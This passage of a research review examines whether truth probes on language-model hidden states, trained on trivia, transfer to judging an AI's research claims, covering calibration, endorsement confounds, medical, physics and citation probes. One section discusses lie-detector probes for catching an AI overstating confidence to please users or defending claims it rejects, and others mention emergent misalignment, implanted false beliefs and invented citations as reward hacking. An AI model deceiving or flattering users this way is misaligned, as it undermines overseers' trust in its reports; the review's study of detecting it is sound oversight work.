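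An experiment with the training loss supports the same conclusion. Radharapu and colleagues retrained the probes for three judges with cross-entropy instead of Brier loss. ECE rose from 0.06–0.15 to 0.15–0.22 on JudgeBench but fell from 0.12–0.19 to 0.07–0.10 on RewardBench. Brier training was clearly better on the training benchmark's tasks with definite answers, at least for the judges based on Llama 70B and Qwen 32B. The cross-entropy probes probably did better on RewardBench because their higher scores happened to suit an easier benchmark. Neither loss gives a probe information about how accurate the judge will be in a new domain.

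Radharapu and colleagues argue that underconfidence can be an advantage where false positives are harmful, as in medicine or law. Checking a correct claim twice does no harm apart from the expense. But the results don't show that Brier-trained probes are cautious in general. If the probes' scores stay near the model's accuracy on the training data, the same probes should be overconfident on much harder material.

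### Which shifts keep the scale

The size of a change in accuracy is a poor guide to whether a probe's probability scale will survive. Accuracy fell by 46 percentage points between TriviaQA and EntityQuestions with almost no damage to the scale, while a rise of 21 points came with an ECE of 0.398 on MATH-500. It seems to matter more whether the new questions differ from the old ones mainly in something the score already tracks, such as how familiar the model is with their subject. The scale therefore has a good chance of surviving a move between sets of factual questions, or between GSM8K and MATH, but is much less likely to survive a change in the kind of reasoning or a jump in difficulty like the one from MATH to AIME.

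A trivia probe applied to an AI's research claims would probably face both of these problems. Even if it ranked the claims well, a score of 0.9 could not be read as a 90 percent chance of being right. Where the scores of trivia and judge probes stopped matching actual accuracy, they were usually too high on material much harder than the training data and too low on easier material. If a smaller share of new research claims than of trivia answers is right, as seems likely for ambitious claims that nobody has checked, the probe will tend to score the claims too high.

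## What a factual probe measures when the answer is not known

A probe trained on trivia learns to use whatever in the hidden state correlates with right answers, which may not be their truth. Its score could also rise because the model endorses the answer (would call it correct if asked), because the question is easy or about a familiar subject, or because the model is recalling the answer rather than guessing. On trivia, these mostly occur together. For example, a question about a famous city is easy, the model recalls the answer and endorses it, and the answer is usually right. A high AUROC on trivia therefore can't show which of these properties the probe measures. They can easily differ for an unsettled research claim, and someone deciding whether to rely on the claim needs to know whether it is true.

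### Truth and endorsement

Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, built a test from cases where a model misjudges its own answer. Four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered mathematics problems and questions about film actors, eight times each. For every question with both right and wrong answers, Lu picked one of each and asked the model in a separate prompt whether it believed each was correct. Lu kept the pair only if the model was fairly sure of both verdicts, giving "yes" a probability of at least 0.7 or at most 0.3 for each answer. The hidden states come from the end of the answer, before the request for a verdict.

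Let A be the average hidden state of right answers that the model endorses, B that of right answers it rejects, C that of wrong answers it endorses, and D that of wrong answers it rejects. Because models usually judge their own answers correctly, most ordinary training data belongs to A or D, and a probe learns something close to the direction A − D. This direction is the sum of two parts:

e = [(A − B) + (C − D)] / 2

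c = [(A − C) + (B − D)] / 2

Here e is the average change in the hidden state that goes with endorsement, and c is the average change that goes with correctness. Adding them gives A − D, and subtracting c from e gives C − B. The direction A − D therefore scores wrong but endorsed answers higher than right but rejected ones, on average, by

(e + c)·(e − c) = |e|² − |c|²

If endorsement changes the hidden state more than correctness does, the probe sides with the model's verdict whenever the verdict is wrong.

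This usually happened after the early layers. Lu also fitted a direction using only correctness labels, as Marks and Tegmark did, and tested how it transferred from mathematics to films and from films to mathematics. In all eight combinations of model and transfer, the direction tended to rank wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that the model rejected, with an AUROC between 0.57 and 0.87.

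Lu then transferred e and c separately. On the conflicting cases in the new domain, e predicted the model's verdict with an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.93, while c predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.17 to 0.44. Results were similar on MMLU exam questions and TruthfulQA. The part of the probe that transfers therefore follows the model's verdict more closely than the truth.

Oddly, c did worse than chance, and this held even within a single domain in seven of eight cases. One possible reason is that a yes or no records endorsement only coarsely. If the model gives right answers a 0.95 probability of being correct and wrong ones 0.75, it endorses both, but A − C still contains the difference in how strongly it endorses them, so c would partly measure endorsement too. The result shows how hard it is to isolate correctness, but it doesn't rule out that the hidden states contain some information about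 it. Lu also chose the conflicting cases deliberately, so they can't be used to estimate how common such conflicts are. A probe of endorsement predicts correctness well on ordinary trivia, where the model's verdict is usually right, but the verdict is likely to be wrong more often on new research claims.

### Several answers to one question

If a probe measured truth, it should be able to pick out the right answer from several answers to the same question, where difficulty and subject are constant. Xi and colleagues tested this with the ten answers they had sampled for each factual question, using only questions with both right and wrong answers. For Qwen3-14B, the probe's within-question AUROC is 0.650 across the four datasets combined. It is 0.561 on SimpleQA and 0.743 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.948 when all TriviaQA answers are pooled. For Ministral-3-8B, the combined within-question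 figure is 0.637.

Counting how often each answer appears among the ten responses works about as well as the probe, with an AUROC of 0.637 for Qwen and 0.669 for Ministral. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score is about as accurate as taking a majority vote, and far less accurate than a perfect selector would be.

The ordinary AUROC does not reveal this weakness because it hardly depends on comparisons between answers to the same question. On TriviaQA, Qwen gave about 7,290 right answers and 2,710 wrong ones, which form nearly 20 million pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Only 266 questions had answers of both kinds, and ten answers to one question can form at most 25 such pairs. At most 6,650 pairs, or about one in 3,000, therefore compare two answers to the same question. A probe could rank the answers in all of these pairs at random and still have an excellent AUROC if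 it separated the questions the model could answer from those it could not.

An AI doing research will often propose several explanations for one result. A probe that mainly recognises answerable questions would give them all similar scores, so the reader would still have to work out which is right.

### Recall and confident misconceptions

Some errors come from the same process as correct recall. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". The right answer is Honolulu, but Obama's name and Chicago often appear together in the training data, and the same association gives a correct answer when the model is asked where he studied.

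To find such errors, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the rest of the prompt and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They called a wrong answer an associated error if it depended on the name more than right answers did on average, and called the remaining wrong answers unassociated.

For LLaMA-3-8B, a probe on the last token separates right answers from unassociated errors with an AUROC of 0.93, but its AUROC for associated errors is only 0.69. The probability that the model assigns to its answer is a weaker signal, with AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.49 respectively. Cheang and colleagues trained the probe for associated errors on 1,000 of them, so its low AUROC isn't a failure of transfer. They conclude that the hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something. But an AUROC of 0.69 is well above chance, so the probe probably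 detects more than recall.

Associated errors are more common on familiar subjects. For subjects with the most-viewed Wikipedia pages, 14 percent of LLaMA's answers were associated errors and 34 percent were unassociated errors, so 29 percent of all errors were associated. For the least-viewed subjects, about 1 percent of errors were associated. A probe is therefore more likely to miss an error about a subject that appears often in the model's training data.

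Xi and colleagues found a similar problem with multiple-choice questions. They asked Qwen3-14B each MMLU question with its four options in four different orders. They scored the answers with their MMLU probe, so the domain did not change. The table groups the test questions by whether the model's most frequent answer stayed the same across the orders.

| Model's answer across the four orders | Accuracy | Mean probe score | Mean stated confidence |
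|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer, right | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Answer changes | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| Same answer, wrong | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.89 |

This probe is well calibrated on MMLU as a whole, but its average score is 0.67 for answers that the model gives consistently and wrongly. Someone who read that score as a probability would expect two in three of these answers to be right, but only about one in 25 is. The probe also scores them higher than answers that change with the order, which are right about ten times as often. It does score consistent wrong answers well below consistent right ones, whereas the model's stated confidence barely separates the two.

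Asking the model again wouldn't expose such a misconception either, because the model gives the same answer each time. An AI that repeatedly reaches the same wrong conclusion about an experiment could appear consistent and confident, and get a fairly high probe score.

### What hidden states add to cheaper signals

A probe can score well on its own but add little to what a user could learn from the question's difficulty, the wording or the model's token probabilities. One way to test for this is to compare it with a probe that reads a different model's hidden states. *Masked by Consensus* trained probes to predict from the question whether a model would answer correctly, using either that model's hidden states or those of another model of similar size. On mathematics, the two did about equally well. On factual questions, the model's own hidden states were no better than the best alternative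 for two of the three models.

But the models were right or wrong on the same questions about 80 percent of the time in the factual datasets, so a probe could do well by predicting which questions were hard for any model. On questions where two models differed, a model's own hidden states had a consistent advantage of about 5 percent for facts but none for mathematics. So some of the signal on factual questions is specific to the model, as one would expect if the probe partly detects what that model can recall.

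Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, controlled for difficulty more directly. The model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and passes each token through the same layers four times. It solved artificial logic puzzles, and the probe used its hidden states from the first 48 tokens of reasoning, only in attempts where the model had not yet stated an answer. The baseline at first used only the probabilities of those tokens. For a new, harder set of puzzles, Kirin added simple features of the question to the baseline, such as its length and the number of steps in the proof.

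Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, used an even stronger baseline that combined the text of the question and answer, the token probabilities and the agreement between repeated answers. They tested it on two cybersecurity tasks, recalling the identifier of a technique or software weakness and answering multiple-choice questions. The table shows the AUROC for predicting correctness. The results from Li and colleagues are for Llama-3.1-8B.

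| Task | Baseline | Baseline alone | With hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles, original set | Token probabilities | 0.515 | 0.758 |
| Logic puzzles, harder set | Token probabilities and question features | 0.681 | 0.734 |
| Recall of identifiers | Combined text and output signals | 0.971 | 0.975 |
| Multiple choice | Combined text and output signals | 0.769 | 0.808 |

In the logic puzzles, the gain falls from 0.243 to 0.053 between the two rows, and the 95 percent interval for the smaller gain just includes zero. The baseline changed, but the questions also became harder. With the old baseline, the gain on the harder questions was 0.153, so difficulty accounts for much of the fall, but not all.

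Hidden states alone predict errors in recalled identifiers with an AUROC of 0.915, but they add only 0.004 to the baseline because it is already nearly perfect. For multiple choice, hidden states alone do worse (0.792) but add ten times as much. A probe's standalone AUROC is thus a poor guide to how much the probe would add to the information a user already has.

The logic puzzles also allow a comparison between right and wrong attempts at the same puzzle, so difficulty can't explain the result. The probe scored the right attempt higher in 74 percent of 73 pairs, compared with 52 percent for the baseline. However, a simple classifier using only the words of the same 48 tokens reached 75 percent. Wrong attempts tended to state their answers sooner, and in the larger set of 237 pairs, the probe's success came almost entirely from pairs where the wrong attempt answered sooner. The probe may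 have detected a hasty style of reasoning, which is useful to know about but is visible in the text. On grade-school word problems, the probe scored the right attempt higher in 53 percent of 253 pairs, which is not clearly better than chance.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) reports the clearest case of a large gain. Kazei compared probes with the best of four baselines that used the question's wording, subject and expected difficulty. For Llama 3.2 3B, the probe beat the baseline by 21 to 25 percentage points on two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and PopQA. When Kazei moved this probe between datasets, it kept about 81 percent of its margin over always guessing the more common class. For Qwen3-1.7B, the probe was at most 3 points more accurate than the baseline on a new set of factual questions, and it was 2.5 points less accurate on obscure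 facts.

Kazei points out that the developers of Llama 3 trained it to refuse questions it had been answering confidently but wrongly, while the reports on the other models mention no such training. That might have strengthened the signal, although the experiment doesn't test this. The baselines left out the model's token probabilities, which might have accounted for part of the gain. Still, the difference between two small models on similar questions is large enough that nobody should assume a probe's added value for a model without measuring it.

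### A plausible false hypothesis

Suppose an AI research assistant proposes that training a language model to admit uncertainty also makes it less sycophantic. Suppose also that nobody has run the experiment, and that a careful one would find no effect. The hypothesis is false, but most of what a trivia probe might measure would make it look true. The topic is familiar to the assistant because honesty and sycophancy both come up often in writing about language models, and the assistant can recall many associations between them. If the assistant reached the hypothesis through its own reasoning, it probably also endorses the hypothesis.

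For the score to be low because the hypothesis is false, the hidden state would have to contain some sign of how the experiment would turn out. The training data can't include the result, though it may include evidence that bears on it. A good researcher's hunches are right more often than chance, and a model's may be too. The most one can hope for here is that the probe measures a well-informed forecast. (Mathematical conjectures are different in principle, since their truth follows from premises that the model may already have.)

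Suppose, for illustration, that the AI considers 1,000 such hypotheses, of which 300 are true, and endorses 80 percent of the true ones and 50 percent of the false ones. It then endorses 240 true and 350 false hypotheses. Its endorsement is informative, because 41 percent of the hypotheses it endorses are true, compared with 15 percent of those it rejects. But if 90 percent of the trivia answers it endorses are right, a probe that measures endorsement, with a mapping fitted on trivia, would score all 590 endorsed hypotheses at about 0.9. Refitting the mapping on labelled research claims could correct this score to 0.41, but the score still would not separate the 240 true hypotheses from the 350 false ones.

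Low scores are just as hard to interpret as high ones. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) classifies a statement as true if a model's knowledge makes it probable enough to pass a threshold, as false if its negation passes a threshold, and as neither if both fall short. With both thresholds at 0.8, a hypothesis with a probability of 0.6 is neither. Trivia answers are labeled only right or wrong, and many of the wrong ones are guesses about things the model doesn't know. A low score on a research claim may therefore mean only that the model has little basis for judging it. A surprising discovery could get a low score and still be true.

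### Checking whether an AI says what it holds

A probe of endorsement may be more useful for checking whether an AI's statements match its internal verdict. For example, an AI might overstate its confidence in a result to please a user, or defend a hypothesis that it would reject in a neutral setting. Here the model's verdict is the right thing to measure, and researchers can label it without knowing whether the claims are true.

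*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's default belief as the position it consistently takes as an ordinary helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. The researchers establish this belief by sampling five answers to each question, and they count a later answer that contradicts it as a lie. They discard questions where the assistant's own answer is factually wrong, so their tests don't cover sincere mistakes. With a new research claim, the five answers might disagree, which would leave no default belief to compare a statement with.

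Role-play provides some evidence that a probe can distinguish what a model outputs from what it represents as true. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to speak as historical characters, then probed it on false statements that those characters would have believed, such as the claim that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. The models adopted the characters' identities 98 percent of the time, but fine-tuning raised the scores of these false statements by only 0.05, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1.

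Probe scores changed more when training changed the models more deeply. Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on narrow harmful data makes a model behave badly in many unrelated areas. In Llama, it raised the scores of false statements that deny or praise historical atrocities by 0.28. When challenged, the misaligned model defended false claims 56 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for the models trained to play characters. The probe thus reflects at least some of the difference between a model playing a character and a model changing its position.

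Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may measure how coherent or likely a statement is, rather than belief. After the character training, false statements that the characters would have believed scored 0.43 on average, well above ordinary false statements, so a cut-off set with obvious falsehoods could misclassify them. The misaligned models also needed new probes, because fine-tuning had rotated the direction that separates true from false statements. A probe fitted before a model's latest round of training may not work correctly on the updated model.

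Even a perfect check of this kind would not detect an honest mistake. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted false facts in Llama 3.3 70B by fine-tuning it on 40,000 invented documents per fact, mixed with ordinary web pages. As measured by linear probes, plausible falsehoods often resembled genuine knowledge in the model's hidden states, and the model defended them in debate. Falsehoods that contradict basic knowledge, such as an inverse cube law of gravity, remained distinguishable. A model that sincerely reports a plausible implanted falsehood would pass the check, and so could an AI that has drawn a wrong but plausible conclusion from its own experiments.

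## Probes on medical and scientific statements

Few probe experiments use statements like those a scientist would make. The closest ones use answers to medical exam questions, references to published work, physics problems and findings from clinical trials. In most of them, the probe was trained on labelled examples similar to the test items, so the results show what information the hidden states contain but not how well a probe trained on trivia would perform. The few tests of probes trained on other material are more relevant to transfer, and their results are mostly worse.

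### Medical answers in four styles

When a probe fails on a new dataset, the cause is hard to identify because the subject, the wording and the way people wrote the wrong answers all change at once. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* tries to separate these changes within medicine. The researchers took 500 questions from MedQA, which is based on the US medical licensing exam, and paired each with its correct answer and a wrong one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then rewrote every pair in four styles, which gave 4,000 statements. For example, one question is "What is the most frequently encountered etiology of right-sided heart failure?" in textbook style and "Most common etiology R-sided HF?" in the style of a clinical note. The other two styles imitate a patient's question and a casual internet post.

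The language model reads the question, a proposed answer and a request to say whether the answer is correct. The probe uses the hidden state at the end of this prompt, so it judges answers that the model did not write. The researchers trained probes on 400 of the textbook-style facts and tested them on the other 100, using four open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

The probes have a mean AUROC of 0.775 on new textbook statements. This falls to 0.728 for the patient style, 0.696 for the casual style and 0.631 for clinical notes. The average loss is about 0.09, and the researchers conclude that writing style has little effect on the direction that separates true statements from false ones.

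That conclusion depends on how they chose the layer. For each style, they report the layer with the highest AUROC on that style's own test statements, which requires labels in the new style. When they chose the layer using textbook statements alone, as anyone applying a frozen probe to unlabelled text would have to, the average loss was 0.16. Training on a mix of all four styles raised AUROC on the three harder styles by 0.06 on average and lowered it by at most 0.03 on textbook statements.

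The textbook probes also worked to some extent on 84 questions that members of the public had posted online and clinicians had answered. The AUROC was 0.695 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.680 for Llama-3-8B, but only 0.606 and 0.542 for the two smaller Gemma models. The questions were written by people, but Claude extracted the correct claim from each clinician's reply and edited it to make the wrong one.

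Changing the medical specialty mattered much less. The researchers sorted 351 of the facts into 15 specialties, trained probes on seven and tested them on the other eight. Over five random splits, the mean AUROC fell from 0.784 to 0.753. Some specialties were harder than others for every probe, with mean AUROCs ranging from 0.71 for rheumatology to 0.86 for nephrology. If research claims behave similarly, a probe trained on some subfields could work in neighboring ones, provided the claims are written in much the same way.

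### From one medical exam to another

The researchers also applied the frozen MedQA probes, at the layer chosen on MedQA, to two other sets of medical exam questions. MMLU-medical consists of the medical subjects in MMLU, and MedMCQA comes from Indian entrance exams.

| Test set | Wording | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Questions and answers rewritten by Claude | 0.78 |
| MMLU-medical | Original | 0.65 |
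| MedMCQA | Original | 0.56 |
| MedMCQA, 100 items | Questions rewritten as patient cases, answers original | 0.56 |
| MedMCQA, same 100 items | Questions and answers rewritten by Claude | 0.73 |

The loss is 0.12 on MMLU-medical and 0.21 on MedMCQA, where the probes are only slightly better than chance. Transfer in the other direction is also poor, with probes trained on MedMCQA reaching a mean AUROC of 0.607 on MedQA. The researchers describe the MedMCQA loss as about twice the loss from a change of style. But if one chooses the layer using textbook statements in both cases, the loss is 0.21 on MedMCQA and 0.16 from the change of style, which is a larger loss than on MMLU-medical.

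Rewriting the MedMCQA questions in MedQA's format made no difference, so the researchers rule out question format as the cause. By elimination, they suspect the way the exam's wrong answers were written. The last row of the table complicates this explanation, because the probes work almost as well as on MedQA once Claude has reworded the answers too, even though the facts and wrong answers are the same.

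One possibility is that MedMCQA's original answers are worded in a way the probes had never encountered. Claude may also word right and wrong answers slightly differently, and the probes may have learned this difference from its rewrites of MedQA. The researchers mention one such artefact in the rewritten MedMCQA set, the expansion of wrong answers. Claude's wording can't explain all of the probes' performance, because they still have an AUROC of 0.65 on MMLU-medical, which Claude didn't rewrite, and the probes for Llama-3-8B have 0.72 on the same set.

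Frozen probes can follow wording instead of truth. Garg trained a wording-only classifier on statements that one number is larger than another, then tested it on statements that one number is smaller. It got every statement wrong. On the same test, Marks and Tegmark's published probes were 7 percent accurate for Llama-2-13B and 55 percent accurate for Llama-2-70B. A researcher who trains a probe on AI-written research claims, some altered to be false, should therefore check whether a text classifier can distinguish the altered claims from the unaltered ones.

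*Probing the Geometry of Truth* compared probes for Llama-3.1-8B trained on simple factual statements with probes trained on 70 percent of the MMLU questions. On the remaining questions, the probes trained on simple statements generally had the higher AUROC, which suggests that training in the target domain is not always an advantage. Simple statements may give cleaner examples of truth and falsehood than exam questions, many of which the model can't answer. But MMLU questions, like simple statements, have clear right answers, and biology probes did badly in the transfer tests with BioASQ, so this result doesn't settle how well a probe trained on simple statements would do on scientific claims.

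The prompt for the MedQA probes asks the model whether the answer is correct, so a simple alternative is to use the probability the model assigns to "Yes". Averaged over the four styles, this probability ranks answers about as well as the probe does for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, and its ranking worsens less when the style changes. The probe was better by 0.04 to 0.05 for the Gemma models.

### Probabilities for medical statements

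The researchers fitted and tested calibration for the MedQA probes on the same exam. For each of the 16 combinations of model and style, they used about 50 of the 100 held-out facts to fit a calibration mapping and the rest to test it. Mean ECE was 0.341 for raw scores, 0.135 after Platt scaling and 0.234 after isotonic regression, but these figures come from very small samples.

The mean raw ECE of 0.341 is about as bad as it could be for probes with this accuracy. A probe that gave only scores of 0 and 1 would have an ECE equal to its error rate. At the 0.5 cut-off, the probes misclassify about 30 percent of textbook statements, and probably more in the other styles. The ECE therefore suggests that almost all their scores were close to 0 or 1. Such overconfidence is to be expected from probes trained on 800 statements, using hidden states with thousands of dimensions. No single cut-off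 could fix it, since the best cut-off for one of the models ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the style.

The ECE of 0.135 after Platt scaling is harder to interpret, partly because each test covers only about 100 statements. If their scores fill five bins evenly, each bin holds 20 statements, and chance alone will move the share of correct ones by about 0.09 on average. A perfectly calibrated probe would then have a measured ECE of about 0.09, so the recalibrated probes may be closer to calibrated than 0.135 suggests. However, a low ECE would not show that a probe can tell correct statements from incorrect ones. Exactly half of the statements are correct by design, so giving every statement a probability of 0.5 would have an ECE of zero. Because of this even split, the probabilities would also need correcting before use on claims with a different base rate.

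Medical probes can apparently be much better calibrated than the MedQA ones. *Probing Hidden States for Calibrated, Alignment-Resistant Predictions in LLMs* (Berkowitz, Kivelson and colleagues, 2025) introduces PING, a software package that trains small probes on a frozen language model to predict answers directly. On benchmarks including MMLU and MedMCQA, the probes are at least as accurate as the model's written answers, and their ECE is up to 96 percent lower. The paper on the MedQA probes describes PING as training for accuracy and calibration together, and it recommends building calibration into a probe's design.

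The 96 percent figure is a best case, measured against the model's own output rather than another probe. PING presumably also learns from questions like those in the test, so its results are evidence about training within the domain. Its most striking result comes from a model trained by its developers to withhold medical information. The model's written answers on MedMCQA had an accuracy of zero, but PING recovered 87 percent of the lost performance. A model's hidden states can evidently contain medical knowledge that its answers leave out.

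A probe that is well calibrated in one domain can be poorly calibrated in another, even when its inputs are simpler than text. In *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026), probes on blood-cell images had a mean ECE of 0.004 on their own source and 0.348 on images from other sources. Temperature scaling fitted on the original source reduced the second figure only to 0.315, because the probes had almost no calibration error to correct on that source.

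### Invented references

The clearest failure of a general truth probe on scholarly material involves references that a language model made up. For the pre-registered study *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Zain Naboulsi recorded the hypotheses and analysis rules before querying any model. The probed model, Tülu-3-8B, an open model based on Llama 3.1, answered 900 questions about US court cases, scientific papers and medical research, each under four different prompts. Naboulsi checked the references in its answers against databases, and an AI judge searched the web for those that the databases didn't confirm. This left 2,224 real references and 2,363 invented ones for the probe experiment.

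The general probe was trained on 4,026 true and false statements drawn from TruthfulQA and the science questions in SciQ, and its layer was chosen using only statements of this kind. Its AUROC was 0.947 on held-out statements but 0.434 on the references. Even the best of the 33 layers had an AUROC of only 0.528 on the references.

The general probe's AUROC of 0.434 for separating real references from invented ones is indistinguishable from chance. When Naboulsi retrained the probe 20 times with shuffled labels, six of the results were at least as far from 0.5. The score is therefore not good evidence that the probe ranks invented references slightly above real ones, or that reversing it would help. The probe's excellent performance on science questions and common misconceptions did not predict this result.

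A probe trained on references did far better. Naboulsi split the references by question, trained a new probe on half of them and obtained an AUROC of 0.886 on the other half. Question difficulty doesn't seem to explain this result, although a model may invent references mainly when a question is hard. A probe trained to predict a rough measure of difficulty had an AUROC of only 0.522 at detecting invented references. On questions about obscure works or works that don't exist, the probe trained on references reached 0.895 and the difficulty probe 0.530.

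These results are for one small model, with its weights compressed to four bits, because the budget didn't allow the planned test on a 70-billion-parameter version. The two halves also cover the same three fields. If the model invents court cases more often than medical papers, for example, some of the probe's AUROC could come from recognising the field.

The labels also record only whether the cited work exists. Naboulsi had planned a separate category for real works that don't support the claim, but the labelled data contained no such cases. A researcher who relied on the citation probe could still be misled by such a work.

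### Irrelevant details in physics problems

A probe can also help by predicting when a model's confidence is fragile, even if it can't tell whether the answer is right. In *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) built 155 groups of four physics problems that differ only in an irrelevant detail. In one group, the task is to find the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 6 m/s, and only the stated floor area of the laboratory varies. The answer is always 36 joules. Symbolic algebra software checks that the changing detail can't affect the answer.

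Qwen2.5-7B gets all four versions of the kinetic-energy problem right, but the probability it assigns to the correct answer falls by a factor of 2.8 when the irrelevant floor area changes from 10 to 80 square metres. Mishra and colleagues call a group sensitive if this probability falls by a factor of at least 1.65. Qwen2.5-7B is sensitive on 50 percent of the 140 groups in the main analysis and Llama-3.1-8B on 23 percent. The largest falls occur when the irrelevant number almost equals the answer.

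The researchers trained a linear probe to predict sensitivity from Qwen's hidden state before it answers. They held out each of the 135 usable groups in turn, training on the other 134 and testing on the held-out group. The probe was therefore trained in the same domain it was tested on, and it predicts sensitivity rather than correctness.

The researchers compared the probe with several signals that need less compute. The strongest was token entropy, which measures how spread out the model's probabilities for the next token are. They trained a classifier on the entropy using the same labels as the probe, which makes the comparison fairer than one with an untrained baseline.

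| Predictor of sensitivity | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on hidden states | 0.760 | 0.204 |
| Fitted token entropy | 0.727 | 0.214 |

The difference in AUROC between the probe and entropy has a 95 percent interval from −0.074 to 0.141, so the data don't show that the probe is better. The probe has the best Brier score of any single predictor tested, but entropy has the lower ECE. When both methods wrongly flag 10 percent of the stable groups, entropy misses 64 percent of the sensitive ones and the probe misses 71 percent. The probe would have looked much more impressive compared with a classifier that uses only the words of the problem, which has an AUROC of 0.651.

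Much of the probe's success may also come from detecting how difficult a question is. A different probe, trained to predict whether Qwen answers correctly, predicts sensitivity just as well, with an AUROC of 0.766. After Mishra and colleagues removed the part of the sensitivity score that the correctness probe explained, the AUROC was still 0.738, so difficulty doesn't account for all of the probe's success.

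The evidence for transfer is weak even between areas of physics. When the researchers held out all of mechanics, thermodynamics or electricity, the AUROC was 0.750, which was statistically indistinguishable from results with shuffled labels. On 15 groups written after training, the frozen probe had an AUROC of 0.820. That figure mostly reflects a difference between two types of irrelevant detail, since the AUROC within each type was only about 0.67 to 0.69.

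### Evidence strength and truth

A reader may want to know both whether a research claim is true and how well the evidence supports it. A true claim may have little evidence behind it, for example when only one small trial has tested a drug that works. Doctors have also adopted many treatments on apparently good evidence that a later randomised trial overturned. Each new study also changes the evidence for a claim without changing whether the claim is true.

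Claims with stronger evidence are more likely to be true. Suppose that 80 percent of strongly supported claims and 40 percent of weakly supported ones are true, and that the two groups are equally large. A probe that detected only strength of evidence, but did so perfectly, could give calibrated probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4. Its AUROC for separating true claims from false ones would be only 0.71, because it could not rank two claims with equal support. New research claims often rest on a single experiment each, so the probe might give them all nearly the same score.

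Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, tested whether hidden states contain information about the strength of the evidence for a clinical claim. The study uses 45,134 clinical claims and 22 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Of these claims, 20,611 have evidence graded as high, moderate, low or very low in strength. The grades come from two US expert panels on preventive care and public health, and from Trialstreamer, an automatically maintained database of clinical trials.

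The probes were trained on 14,425 graded claims and tested on other claims from the same collection. Their median AUROC, averaged over the four grades, was 0.718, compared with 0.789 for a classifier based only on word and letter frequencies. Adding hidden states to that classifier lowered its AUROC by 0.056 on average and raised it for none of the 22 models. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, had the best probe. These results suggest that the probes mainly detected vocabulary.

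The transfer test supports that reading. Tayebi Arasteh trained probes on two of the frameworks and tested them on the third, which gave a median AUROC of 0.520. Testing on held-out clinical topics instead gave 0.580, with large differences between topics. Changing the grading framework reduced the probes' ranking performance almost to chance, even though this is a much smaller change than moving from trivia to medicine.

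The models' stated grades were also inaccurate. When asked to rate the evidence for a claim, the typical model chose the right grade 22 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for the probe. Tayebi Arasteh concludes that the models carry information about evidence that they fail to express. The comparison is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because always answering "low" would be right 49 percent of the time, more often than either the model or the probe.

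The labels make the models' task even harder. About 96 percent of the graded claims come from Trialstreamer, where the grade depends on how a trial's estimated risk of bias ranks against the other trials in the collection. The model gets only a short statement of the findings and can't infer the trial's rank from it, so a sensible judgement about the evidence could easily disagree with the label.

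Tayebi Arasteh also trained probes to flag claims with low or very low grades. The probes have a median AUROC of 0.692, so they can help someone decide which claims to check first. However, their raw probabilities have Brier scores between 0.2 and 0.3. Since 73 percent of the test claims have these two grades, giving every claim a probability of 0.73 would do better, with a Brier score of just under 0.20.

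The study also shows how easy it is to mistake an evidence probe for a truth probe. In the full collection, the direction for evidence strength predicts truth with an AUROC of 0.842, because the truth of most strongly graded claims is settled. In a subset that balances truth within each grade, the AUROC falls to 0.504. Tayebi Arasteh takes this as evidence that the models represent evidence strength and truth separately. But a probe can identify the grade almost perfectly in the balanced subset (0.999), compared with 0.718 in the full collection. It may be detecting which database a claim came from, and there is no reason to expect that to predict truth.

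### Unfamiliar and unsettled claims

These tests resemble checking an AI's research claims in that the statements use technical language and many of the wrong ones are plausible. The citation experiment produces errors in the most realistic way, since the model invented the references while answering questions. In the medical exam tests, people wrote the wrong answers to tempt students, and the language model only read them. A probe that detects errors written by people may not detect errors the model makes itself.

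The greatest difference between exam questions and open research questions is that the exam answers were already known, and the relevant facts probably appear many times in the models' training data. A probe can therefore do well on exam questions by detecting recall, but no model can recall the answer to an open research question.

Some of the MedQA results seem to show that familiarity isn't necessary. In all 16 combinations of model and style, the probes ranked answers about rare diseases at least as well as answers about common ones. For Qwen2.5-7B in the patient style, the AUROC was 0.880 for rare diseases and 0.748 for common ones. But only 38 of the 500 facts concerned rare diseases, and most differences were within sampling error. Rare diseases also appear in medical textbooks, often with distinctive terms that may make right answers easier to recognise.

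The physics problems are only partly new. The model has to calculate an answer from numbers it may never have seen together, but the method is standard. Many research claims, however, depend on an experiment that nobody has run.

Forecasting is closer to judging research claims, because the outcome is unknown when the model makes its prediction. Sarfati and colleagues trained probes on the hidden states of Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model fine-tuned for forecasting, as it answered questions from the OpenForesight set. The probes were substantially better calibrated than the model's own forecasts, and the same was true for GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air.

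This result is the best available sign that hidden states can improve probabilities for unsettled questions. But these probes learned from forecasts, so the result supports training probes in the domain where they will be used and doesn't show that a trivia probe would work there. Forecasting questions are also better training material than research claims because they usually resolve by a known date, while a research claim may remain unsettled until someone funds the experiment.

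## How many labelled examples are enough to refit the mapping

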